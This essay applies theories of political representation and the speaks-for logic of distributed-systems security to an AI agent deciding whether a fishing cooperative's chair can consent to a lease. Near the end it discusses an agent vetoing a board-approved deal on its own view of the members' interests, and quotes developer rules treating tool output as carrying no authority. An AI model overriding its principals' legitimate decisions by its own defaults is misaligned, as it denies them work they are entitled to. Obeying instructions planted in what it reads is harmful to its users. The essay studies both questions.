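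The most troubling case is when the listener deliberately picks the spokesperson. In December 1955, during the bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, Mayor Gayle met a delegation of Black residents and asked who their spokesman was. Everyone looked at Martin Luther King Jr. The following month, the mayor met three little-known Black ministers from outside King's organization and told the press that they had agreed to a settlement. The settlement would have reserved ten seats at the front of each bus for white passengers and ten at the back for Black passengers.

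Salkin doesn't think the mayor conferred the role on the ministers, because the mayor did not believe they spoke for anyone. He wanted other people to believe they did, so that he could stop negotiating with King. The boycott continued for most of the year. A buyer is trying something similar when the board refuses and it then sends its agent around the harbour until somebody says yes.

### Telling a representative from an impostor

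One objection is that these theories give no way to distinguish a representative from an impostor. If someone represents the members whenever he is treated as speaking for them, a con artist who fools the agent represents them just as much as King represented the boycotters.

Salkin replies that the objection conflates whether a listener has given someone the role with whether the listener should have. The speaker still has influence even when the listener is mistaken. If anything, saying that the con artist represents nobody would hide the damage, because her words are now changing how the buyer sees 300 people. Salkin adds that audiences already have this power, so her theory does not give it to them.

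Rehfeld's theory could offer a further reply in some cases. If the buyer's rule requires a board resolution and the con artist forges one, she has not satisfied the rule, even though the buyer thinks she has. But the reply fails if the buyer's rule is to trust anyone who sounds confident.

Salkin's reply defends a theory of influence well, but it is much less useful to an agent that has to decide whether it has the cooperative's consent. The agent needs to know whether the speaker's power came from the members or only from the agent's own belief, and the theory sets that question aside. Hobbes's rule that feigned authority binds only the person who feigned it depends on this difference.

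Critics have a related worry about Saward's approach, which they call a "normative dead end". Suppose the members want the lease because the skipper spent the winter telling them that the compressors were about to fail. Checking her claim to speak for them against their wishes would then mean checking it against wishes she had produced. The political theorist Lisa Disch answers that people should examine how such wishes form, including who gets to make claims, how they publicize them and what chance others have to respond. In the harbour, that would mean asking whether anyone who thought the compressors were fine had a chance to say so. This seems a sensible test, and it allows for honest persuasion, since a member who heard both sides and then agreed with the skipper wants the lease as genuinely as anyone.

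### When self-appointed representatives are democratic

In *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2018), Laura Montanaro argues that self-appointed representatives can count as democratic when they speak for people whom a decision affects, and those same people can authorize them and hold them to account. Without an election, people might do this by joining or leaving an organization, or by publicly endorsing or rejecting what it says in their name.

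The conditions fail when the people authorizing a spokesperson are not the people affected. Donors who dislike a charity's campaign can stop giving, but the poor people it speaks for usually have no support to withdraw.

Suppose 90 members, nearly all of them large-boat owners, cheer when the skipper speaks in favour of the lease on the quay. The lease's August clause mainly hurts the small-boat owners, and hardly any of them are there. The skipper has real support and can lose it, but she answers to the large-boat owners, while the small-boat owners will run out of ice. She would come closer to meeting Montanaro's conditions if she held open meetings where the small-boat owners could disown her.

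In *Democracy within, justice without*, Salkin answers the sceptics' charge that informal representatives are unauthorized and unaccountable by assigning them duties, especially when they speak for oppressed or marginalized groups. They should consult the people they speak for, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate their dissent. She asks less of people who never wanted the role, though they may have to disavow it if they have significant influence. The skipper who learns that the agent is about to act on "everyone's fine with it" should probably correct the record, since it would take her only one message.

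All of this would make her a better spokesperson. But cheering a speech is weaker than authorizing someone in Hobbes's sense, and the 90 members may not have given her power over anything.

### Evidence of a wish, or a promise that binds

The skipper can certainly supply evidence. She may know better than the chair does which members oppose the lease and why. The value of her report depends on whether she asked 60 members or overheard six, and on which boats they own. Others can also check such a report. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, opposed nuclear diplomacy with Iran in 2015 and called himself the emissary of the entire Jewish people, a critic replied that 52% of American Jews supported the diplomacy.

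An audience can give a speaker influence over what it believes, but it cannot give her the power to make promises on a group's behalf. In 1895 the Black educator Booker T. Washington, whom nobody had elected, pledged to white southerners "the patient, sympathetic help of my race". The speech had great influence because many audiences treated him as the voice of Black Americans, but it is hard to see how it could have obligated any other Black American. According to Salkin's *Speaking for Others*, a representative needs the group's authorization to have the power to make concessions on its behalf.

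This must be right about consent. If a listener's belief were enough, the buyer could acquire the ice plant by choosing whom to believe.

Whether a group can authorize someone without a formal procedure is more controversial. Salkin thinks it can, either beforehand or by ratifying what the person has done. If a representative authorized in this way makes a commitment for the group, she may even be entitled to criticize members who do not follow through. A sceptic will ask how many members had to support her, whether silence counted as support, and how absent members were treated. Formal procedures exist largely to settle such questions before anyone has a stake in the answers.

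Suppose 250 of the 300 members gather on the quay and, by a show of hands, ask the skipper to settle the lease on the terms she has described. If she does, those 250 can hardly complain that she acted without them. Hobbes, who allowed unwritten commissions, might say that each of them had authorized her. So it seems that an informal representative can sometimes bind people. But the 250 could authorize her to do only what they had the right to do themselves. If the plant belongs to the cooperative, the power to lease it belongs to whichever body the articles name, and the other 50 members agreed to be bound by those articles, not by an informal vote. The agent could present the vote to the board as a strong reason to grant the lease, but would still have to wait for the board's answer.

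## How to check a chain of authority: the speaks-for relation in computer security

Suppose the board does answer, and the buyer's agent receives a digitally signed message in the chair's name granting the ten-year lease. The agent has to connect the signature to a key, the key to a person, the person to an office and the office to the cooperative. A computer on a network has the same problem whenever it receives a request from a distant machine to open a file. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes a logic for checking such chains and a system that uses it. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues) covers the mathematics behind the logic.

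### Saying and speaking for

The logic separates authentication from authorization. *Authentication* means determining who made a statement, and *authorization*, in the computing sense, means determining whether that party is trusted on it. When the chair's message arrives, the agent must find out whose consent the message expresses and whether that party can lease out the plant.

A *principal* is anything that can make a statement, such as a person, a machine, a key, a role or a group. Only a channel, such as a wire or an encryption key, can make a statement directly to a computer. So the agent receives a statement signed with a key and has to infer that it came from the chair.

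"A says s" means that a listener may proceed as though A had uttered s, even if A was absent and never saw s. "A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, gives the central rule:

If A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s.

The speaks-for relation is transitive, so if a key speaks for a person and the person speaks for a company, the key speaks for the company.

Under the *handoff rule*, B can create such a link by saying that A speaks for B, and anyone who already speaks for B can create it in the same way. Lampson and colleagues justify the rule by pointing out that without it, A could ask B to repeat each of A's statements, with the same effect as long as B is competent and reachable.

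Principals can also combine:

- **Joint statements.** A ∧ B says s when A and B both say s.
- **Quoting.** "A quoting B" says s when A says that B says s. A could be mistaken or lying. The popular skipper who reported that the members agree was quoting them, and her report alone does not make it their statement.
- **Roles.** "A as R" is A acting in role R, usually with reduced powers. A system manager might work as an ordinary user most of the time to avoid costly mistakes.
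- **Groups.** A group's members are the principals that speak for it. Lampson and colleagues use the simplest version, in which any single member speaks for the whole group, and note that speaking for the US Congress takes a majority of both houses.

The simplest version suits a group like "staff who may use this printer", but in a cooperative it would let any of the 300 members lease out the ice plant.

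### The lease, line by line

Call the chair Mori, and let s be "the buyer may have the ice plant for ten years". Suppose the cooperative's articles say that any four of its seven directors, acting together, speak for it. Four of them, D₁ to D₄, have signed a resolution that lets Mori speak for it as chair. The agent can then reason as follows:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | K says (Chair says s) | The signature on the message matches key K |
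| 2 | K ⇒ Mori | A registry that the agent trusts has certified the key |
| 3 | Mori says (Chair says s) | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Mori as Chair says s | Line 3 and the definition of a role |
| 5 | D₁ ∧ D₂ ∧ D₃ ∧ D₄ ⇒ Cooperative | The articles |
| 6 | D₁, D₂, D₃ and D₄ each say (Mori as Chair ⇒ Cooperative) | Their signatures on the resolution |
| 7 | D₁ ∧ D₂ ∧ D₃ ∧ D₄ says (Mori as Chair ⇒ Cooperative) | Line 6 and the rule for joint statements |
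| 8 | Mori as Chair ⇒ Cooperative | Lines 5 and 7 and the handoff rule |
| 9 | Cooperative says s | Lines 4 and 8 |

Before it can rely on s, the agent also needs the premise that the cooperative is trusted on leases of the plant. Abadi and colleagues write this as "A controls s", meaning that if A says s, then s holds. The cooperative controls the lease if it owns the plant.

For request (c), all nine lines could hold with "every member's catch share falls by a tenth" in place of s. The last premise would be false if the shares belong to the members individually, because the cooperative does not control them. The logic can therefore express the medieval distinction between what belongs to a body and what belongs to its members, but someone has to tell the computer what belongs to each.

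If D₄ has not signed, line 7 is missing and the agent can establish only that Mori, as chair, has approved. If the registry's certificate is missing, it can establish only that the holder of some key has approved. In either case it should stop. Lampson and colleagues want systems to be "fail-secure", so that a fault may block legitimate access but never allows access that should have been denied.

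The same caution can block a legitimate lease. Under the Japanese statute on fishery cooperatives, three directors can carry a vote at a meeting of four, but their signatures would not satisfy line 5. A cooperative under that law would need a different rule and evidence of who attended.

Line 2 also gives the registry the power to impersonate Mori, because it could certify one of its own keys as Mori's. Lampson and colleagues therefore treat the registry as speaking for everyone whose keys it certifies.

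The logic's treatment of roles creates a less obvious problem. Since a role is meant to reduce a person's powers, Lampson and colleagues assume that A speaks for "A as R". Anything Mori says without mentioning a role, even a lunch order, then counts as said by Mori as chair and, by line 8, as said by the cooperative.

One solution is to make the office a principal in its own right, with a key that Mori uses only for official business. *A Formal Semantics for SPKI* (Howell and Kotz, 2000) describes a kind of name that could serve this purpose. SPKI is an experimental internet protocol for certificates that state what a key's holder may do. In it, "Alice's barber" refers to whoever Alice says it does. "The cooperative's chair" would likewise refer to whoever the cooperative says it does, so the office could pass to a successor without anyone rewriting the grants that mention it.

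### Authority without limit

Line 8 lets Mori do far more than sign one lease. Plain speaks-for covers every statement, so Mori could also make the cooperative say yes to a new voting rule. Mori could even use the handoff rule to let a cousin speak for the cooperative. This is close to the unlimited authority that Hobbes's subjects give their sovereign.

The resemblance is only partial, because Hobbes's author owns the representative's act and must answer for it, while B in "A ⇒ B" only counts as having spoken. Abadi (2006) acknowledges in *Access Control in a Core Calculus of Dependency* that the meaning his calculus gives to statements does not directly explain responsibility or authority. We can use the logic to show that the cooperative said yes, but who pays if the plant burns down is still a legal question.

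Howell and Kotz limit the relation by letting A speak for B *regarding* a set of statements T. If A says something in T, B says it too, but A's other statements are not attributed to B. T works much like a medieval special mandate. If line 8 covered only leases under five years, line 9 would not follow, because s is about a ten-year lease.

Limits also carry along a chain. If C speaks for B regarding S, and B speaks for A regarding T, then C speaks for A regarding whatever is in both S and T. Suppose the articles let any four directors speak for the cooperative regarding leases under five years, and four directors let the chair speak for them regarding leases of up to ten years. That chain lets the chair grant only leases under five years.

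Restrictions on a delegate's authority can fail when the delegate makes contradictory statements. Under Howell and Kotz's definition, authority over a statement includes authority over its denial, so a chair trusted only on the lease could say both that the buyer may have the plant and that the buyer may not. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the logic would then attribute every statement to the cooperative, including approval of the new voting rule. SPKI avoids this because its certificates cannot express both a statement and its negation.

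A chair using such a system can say yes or stay silent. This is a sensible default for consent, because silence does not grant the lease. But a cooperative needs some other way to withdraw a yes.

### Thresholds, and the board that contradicts itself

A rule such as "any four of seven directors" is short for a list of joint statements, one for each possible set of four. Howell and Kotz write out the three pairs for a two-of-three rule. A four-of-seven rule would need 35 statements, and for "any 151 of 300 members" the number of statements would have 89 digits, so practical software has to count signatures instead.

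A threshold rule can also bring back the discursive dilemma, in which majorities of the board accept both conditions for the lease but reject the lease itself. If any four directors speak for the cooperative on every subject, the cooperative says that the price is fair, that the buyer is reliable and that these two conditions are enough. A principal in this logic also says whatever follows from its statements, so the cooperative says that the lease should go ahead.

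The four directors who oppose the lease can also sign a statement that the cooperative should not enter it. The cooperative has then contradicted itself, although no single director has. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the cooperative counts as saying everything. Limiting the directors' joint authority to the question of the lease prevents this, because any two groups of four on a board of seven share a member, and they cannot give opposite answers unless that member signs both.

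### Rules that let authority spread too far

The handoff rule looks harmless because it only lets a principal decide who speaks for it. Abadi and colleagues found that it is too strong for groups. Suppose the 300 members form a group called Members, and each of them speaks for it. One skipper, perhaps in return for a favour, signs a statement that the buyer speaks for Members:

1. Skipper ⇒ Members.
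2. Skipper says (Buyer ⇒ Members).
3. So Members says (Buyer ⇒ Members).
4. By the handoff rule, Buyer ⇒ Members.

The buyer can now consent to its own lease in the members' name. Abadi and colleagues therefore allow handoff only where someone has judged it appropriate. Lampson and colleagues adopt the general rule for simplicity, but say in a footnote that assuming only some instances of it would be better. Handoff is less dangerous in the lease derivation because it requires four directors.

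Another natural-looking axiom holds that if s is true, every principal says s. In *Calculi for Access Control*, Abadi points out that in ordinary logic this axiom has the strange consequence that whenever A says something, either it is true or A says everything. Suppose Mori honestly but mistakenly says that the compressors are sound. Because they are not sound, the axiom implies that Mori also says they are not. He has then contradicted himself and so says everything, including yes to the lease of the plant.

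Abadi's 2006 paper keeps the axiom but blocks this result by using constructive logic, which requires evidence for a statement or its denial instead of assuming that one must hold. In that system, the handoff rule follows from more basic rules, which gives it a better foundation. Handoff is still dangerous for any group whose members can each speak for all the others.

Two people who separately sign the same statement have not necessarily made a joint one. Abadi gives the example of a policy requiring approval from an adult club member. Separate approvals from a club member and an adult are not enough, since the member may be a child and the adult an outsider. Likewise, signatures from a director and a small-boat owner do not show that any director who owns a small boat agreed.

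The designers have not settled on one correct set of rules. Abadi (2008), in *Variations in Access Control Logic*, compares several candidates, some based on the idea that a principal should have no more power than its task requires. Garg and Abadi, in *A Modal Deconstruction of Access Control Logics*, prove for several versions of the logic that a program can always determine whether a given conclusion follows. A cooperative could at least use such a program to test its rules before adopting them. The test could have shown that one skipper was able to let the buyer speak for everyone.

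### When the authority ends

Every certificate in a chain can have an expiry date, and the proof is valid only until the first certificate expires. If Mori's key is valid for two years but the board's resolution only until June, the agent cannot use the chain in July.

Waiting for a certificate to expire is a slow way to remove a dishonest chair. Shorter-lived certificates speed up removal but need constant renewal, and a computer that is always available to renew them is harder to protect than one that is usually offline. In the design by Lampson and colleagues, a well-guarded offline authority issues a long-lived certificate that is valid only with a short-lived countersignature from an online server. An attacker who takes over the online server cannot authorize anyone new, but can delay a revocation.

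Suppose the secretary's server countersigns Mori's authority for 30 minutes at a time, and the board dismisses Mori at noon. If the server last countersigned at 11:50, Mori could still convince an outsider until 12:20.

Howell and Kotz describe a one-time check for a single important request. The listener sends a newly generated code, and the party in charge of revocation approves only that request. The extra message is justified when the stakes are high, as with a ten-year lease.

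As under Hobbes's rules, a lease that the chair signed while the grant was in force does not end when the grant does.

### From file servers to AI agents

Engineers have used this logic in working systems. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes an operating system with a component that checks credentials by the logic's formal rules. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Grey, a system in which mobile phones replace door keys. In an example from Abadi's *Calculi for Access Control*, Jon wants to open a door but his phone cannot prove that Mike allows it, so it sends Mike's phone a request for help. Any of four grants would be enough. Three would let Jon speak for one of Mike's roles, such as "Mike's student", and the fourth would cover only that door.

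The buyer's agent also has to prove its authority to the cooperative. Lampson and colleagues use the notation "B for A" for a delegate B acting on behalf of A. A must delegate and B must accept, because both contribute to what the pair says. By this standard, nobody could have made the skipper the members' delegate without her knowledge.

Keeping both names visible lets a listener trust one party and refuse the other. Abadi and colleagues mention a file server that refuses requests from a workstation known to be malicious, even when a legitimate user is logged on there. Similarly, a cooperative could accept instructions from the buyer in person but not from the buyer's software.

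*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes credentials of this kind for AI agents. The credentials would extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two protocols that websites already use for logins and permissions. A user could limit what an agent may do, and others could trace whose authority it was using. The paper also proposes translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit.

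Translating the user's instruction into a definite set of permitted terms is likely to be the hardest part. If the instruction is "Get us a sensible lease on the ice plant," whoever writes the terms decides whether they include an option to renew. If the translation is wrong, the agent can have a valid proof that it was allowed to do something its user never intended.

### What the proof takes on trust

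Lampson and colleagues say their theory lets people state their assumptions about trust precisely, work out the consequences and then decide whether they like them. One assumption in the lease derivation is that only Mori uses Mori's key. If Mori lends the key to an assistant, the proof will still name Mori. SPKI lets an issuer forbid the recipient of a power from passing it on, but Howell and Kotz think such bans are futile because they tempt people to share their keys or set up a program that signs on request.

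The proof would also look the same if somebody had threatened the four directors into signing, because a signature passes the mathematical check whether or not the signer was threatened.

A signature also doesn't show that the signer understood the document. A director's key signs the whole lease, including the August clause, even if the director never read that clause. And because the nine lines of the proof don't cover how the lease affects the members, the same proof would work for a ruinous lease.

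The proof for request (a) does not cover what happens after access. As Abadi notes, access control typically does not prevent information from flowing onward. If all nine lines are valid, the buyer's agent can read the landing schedule, and it could then send every boat's movements to a rival fleet.

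## Which kind of representation an AI agent needs before acting on a group's yes

Suppose Mori is the cooperative's chair, holds office lawfully and signed the message with a key that nobody else uses. The buyer's agent still has to decide whether this is enough for each of the three requests: reading the landing schedule, leasing the ice plant, and changing the catch shares and the voting rule.

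The agent could accept any yes that falls within the chair's formal powers. It could also require the act to serve the members' interests, as far as it can judge them. Or it could ask for stronger approval when an act takes more from the members. AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, which give the agent a starting point.

### What the developers' rules cover

OpenAI reorganized its rules, the Model Spec, around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and care, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model's work affects. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits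 set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one.

The earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), ranks OpenAI's instructions above a developer's, and a developer's above a user's. Quoted text and anything the model reads through a tool, such as a web browser, have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates it. So if Mori emails the agent to demand a deposit by Friday, the agent should treat the demand as information to consider on the buyer's behalf. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that a model may treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. An agent that the buyer has told to book a viewing could therefore follow the steps on the cooperative's booking page.

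Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Claude, which should give weight to instructions from Anthropic, businesses that build on the model, and users. Claude should also consider other people's interests, but it need not follow their instructions.

Both rankings concern who may tell the agent what to do. They do not determine whether Mori's yes commits 300 fishermen, because Mori can have authority over the ice plant without having any over the agent. When the source of an instruction is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to check with the user before doing anything with serious consequences. But the user here is the buyer, who can confirm only that they want the lease, not that Mori can commit the fishermen to it.

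Anthropic asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview", and this guidance is easier to extend to groups. If the cooperative ran its own agent and Mori were the user, another member's catch share would presumably fall outside Mori's purview.

Anthropic also wants Claude to be warier of unverified messages that loosen its restrictions than of ones that ask for more caution. By similar reasoning, the buyer's agent could pause on an unverified message that the board has withdrawn its approval, while still requiring proof that the board approved in the first place. A rival bidder could abuse this by sending false withdrawals, but the agent would usually lose only the time it takes to ask the board.

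### Relying on formal authority alone

An agent that relies on formal authority checks whether the law, the articles and the record of appointment give a person the power to say yes for the group. If they do, the agent goes ahead.

This policy is predictable. Two agents with the same documents should usually reach the same answer, and the members can tell in advance what will commit them. If they dislike the result, they can narrow the chair's powers. The policy also leaves them free to make a bargain an outsider would think foolish, just as an owner who lends her camera on a whim has still consented.

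Its weakness is that it accepts the chair's agreement even when the chair serves the other side. If the buyer has promised Mori a job, every document can be in order while Mori negotiates for the buyer. A majority can also use the procedure against the minority. If two-thirds of the votes can change the catch shares, 200 members could halve the shares of the other 100 without breaking any rule.

A defender can answer that courts and elections exist to deal with such abuses, and that an outsider's software should not try to replace them. This answer works well when the members can undo the act or recover their losses. It is much weaker when the act discloses information, which they cannot take back, or adds a voting rule that makes the next election harder to win.

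### Adding a judgment about the members' interests

An agent can do work that few members have time for. It can read the accounts, compare the rent with rents elsewhere and estimate how much ice the fleet will need in August. It might then discover that the small boats will run short, which a check of the chair's authority would miss. This policy adds a condition to formal authority, so it cannot make an unauthorized lease authorized. Its worst possible result is blocking a lease that should have gone ahead.

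Refusing can still be a serious mistake. Suppose the board accepts a low rent because the buyer has agreed to keep the harbour's only repair yard open. An agent that rejects the lease as a bad bargain overrules the people who know what the yard is worth to them. The language models that Fulay and colleagues tested as trustees often moved towards their default opinions, so an agent's estimate of the members' interests may partly reflect its own defaults. And if most buyers use the same model, the cooperative could get the same refusal from most of them.

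The agent's standards also come from a company that the fishermen did not choose. According to a critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic's constitution borrows the symbolic authority of public law for a corporate product. Anthropic could reply that an agent that declines a deal is only deciding what it will take part in, as a human broker may. That reply seems fair for one broker, but less fair for a model that acts for half the buyers on the coast.

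The agent also works for the buyer, and if its developer rewards it for closing deals, it may conclude too easily that the lease is good for everyone.

OpenAI's 2025 rules leave little room for a veto based on the members' interests. A model may push back politely but should respect the user's final decision, and it must not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". It also may not contact people on its own initiative to solve a problem, so it could not warn the small-boat owners unless the buyer asked. Anthropic leaves more room because it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules and wants Claude to consider the wellbeing of people it does not work for.

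Under either company's rules, the agent could tell the buyer that the August clause may leave 140 boats without ice and suggest asking whether the board knows. This seems the best use of its judgment because it gets the members' representatives to look at the problem and leaves the decision to them.

### Matching the approval to the act

Under the third policy, an agent needs different approval for different acts. The best argument for this is that a single standard will be too strict for small requests or too lax for large ones. Anthropic thinks firm rules make the most sense when errors would be very harmful, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation. All three conditions apply to the catch shares and the voting rule, but much less to an ordinary request for information.

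For request (a), the landing schedule, Mori should show authority to share it, such as an entry in the register of officers and an article that puts the chair in charge of daily business. Requiring a board vote on every file would halt that business. The agent can also ask for less information. If the buyer only wants to know how much ice the fleet uses, daily totals for the whole harbour would be enough and would not reveal where any one boat will be.

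For request (b), the ice plant, the agent should look for an express mandate that covers a ten-year lease on these terms, or for a board vote on the lease itself. It should send the full text to all seven directors so nobody has to rely on Mori's summary of the August clause. If it knows about the job offer, it should ask for a vote without Mori. If the articles reserve long leases for the general meeting, the board's vote is not enough.

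The catch shares and the voting rule in **request (c)** need separate approvals. The new voting rule has to go through the amendment procedure, under the old rule. By the medieval test, each member whose catch share would shrink has to agree to the change, unless the members joined under articles that let a fixed majority reduce the shares.

Requiring individual agreement need not let one member block the whole deal. Suppose the shares are equal and the buyer wants a tenth of the total catch. If 200 members each give up 15% of their share, the buyer gets the tenth and the other 100 keep their full shares. The same arrangement could reduce the catch to save the fish, although the willing members would then bear the whole loss.

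A buyer can disguise the kind of act it is asking for by splitting it into smaller ones. Ten consecutive one-year leases signed on the same day amount to a ten-year lease, so the agent should consider their combined effect. This brings back some of the agent's own judgment, but an agent can establish how long a lease lasts, or whether it takes something from individual members, more easily than whether it is good for them.

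The policy could also shut out groups that keep no records. For example, thirty families who share a well may have no board or minutes. The agent would have to accept other evidence from them, such as a meeting that every family knew about and could attend.

Even a proper vote may come too late to help the people affected much. People who call for a group's informed consent, for example to an engineering project, may mean that the group must agree as an entity. They may instead be thinking of what the group does for its individual members, or want the people affected to take part at several stages of the decision. A board vote on finished terms secures the group's agreement as an entity, but gives the small-boat owners no chance to get the August clause changed. If the agent sends the board an early draft to circulate, they have that chance.

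### How much a check is worth

Matching determines what approval the agent needs. The agent must then decide how much to spend on finding out whether the approval is real. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4% of such claims are false, and that a check costs 500 and catches nine false claims in ten. If *p* is the chance of a false claim, *d* the share of false claims that the check catches, *H* the harm from acting on one and *c* the cost of the check, then the check pays when

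*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

| Harm if the claim is false | Average loss without the check | Average loss with the check | Cost of the check plus the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 8,000 | 800 | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4 | 504 |

The check is worthwhile when the harm exceeds about 13,900, so it is clearly justified at 200,000 but not at 1,000. A cheaper check can still be worthwhile below that threshold. If looking Mori up in the register costs 20 and is equally reliable, it saves 36 on average even when the harm is only 1,000.

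When the harm is 200,000, a second check of the same kind saves about another 720, so it is still worth 500. A third would save only about 72. These figures assume that each check can catch what the others missed, so asking Mori twice would not count as two checks, though asking Mori and then the board's secretary might.

Checks can also reject a genuine yes. If a check rejects 2% of genuine yeses, and each lost deal costs the two sides 30,000, the average cost across all cases, genuine or not, is 576, which is more than the check itself costs. The check would still be worth running for the lease, since it saves 7,200.

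The agent rarely knows the chance of a false claim. If that chance were 0.2% instead of 4%, the check would save only 360 on the lease and would not be worth making. The chance also depends on the checking policy. Once people learn that agents never check a claim when the harm is below 13,900, cheats will keep their requests just under that figure. Checking some small requests at random would make this riskier.

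The buyer should set the budget for checks beforehand. OpenAI wants an agent and its user to agree on what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop for approval. An agent without permission to spend 500 on a check would have to ask the buyer, who might be in a hurry to sign.

### Losses that the sum misses

The answer depends on whose losses the agent counts. Under Hobbes's rules, the buyer bears the loss from a false claim, so it has its own reason to check. Under the British statute, the society can bear the loss instead, and a buyer that counted only its own losses might never check. The harm in the formula therefore has to include harm to the society's members.

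The total also doesn't show how the loss is spread. A loss of 200,000 split evenly among 300 members costs each about 667, but if it falls on ten small-boat owners, each loses 20,000 and may go out of business.

Averages are a poor guide to irreversible harm. A buyer that signs hundreds of leases can offset one bad lease with the others, but the cooperative has only one ice plant and one voting rule. OpenAI wants its models to prefer steps that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption to users and other people. The agent could first propose a one-season lease, with any extension requiring a new board vote.

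People can also suffer a wrong without losing money. Suppose the buyer takes a tenth of a member's catch share without asking and pays 5,000 into her account, the price she would have accepted. She is no poorer than if she had sold it, but the buyer has wronged her by taking something that was hers to sell or keep. A small expected loss therefore cannot excuse an agent that acts knowing she has not agreed.

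In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, the AI researcher Critch describes boundaries as a concept missing from the axioms of game theory and bargaining theory. The *«Boundaries» Sequence* aims to connect this gap to gaps in some approaches to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and then to risks to humanity's survival. The catch share shows why such a concept might matter, since in a model that records only who ends up with what, the sale and the taking would be the same event.

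A utility theorist could answer that the model should include the member's wish to be asked. But if that wish is worth 300 to the member, the buyer could skip asking whenever it gains more than 300 by doing so. A boundary that settles whose decision this is before anyone compares gains would not allow that.

*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* uses game theory to argue that it makes sense for boundaries to last. This is encouraging when a buyer expects to deal with the cooperative for ten years, because the buyer needs the members' goodwill. A buyer that plans to take what it can and leave has less reason to respect the members' boundaries, so an agent that respected boundaries only when doing so was advantageous would fail the members when they most needed protection.

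In the harbour case, the idea suggests at least two kinds of boundary, one around the cooperative's property and one around each member's. An agent would still need the articles and the register to find out where those boundaries are.
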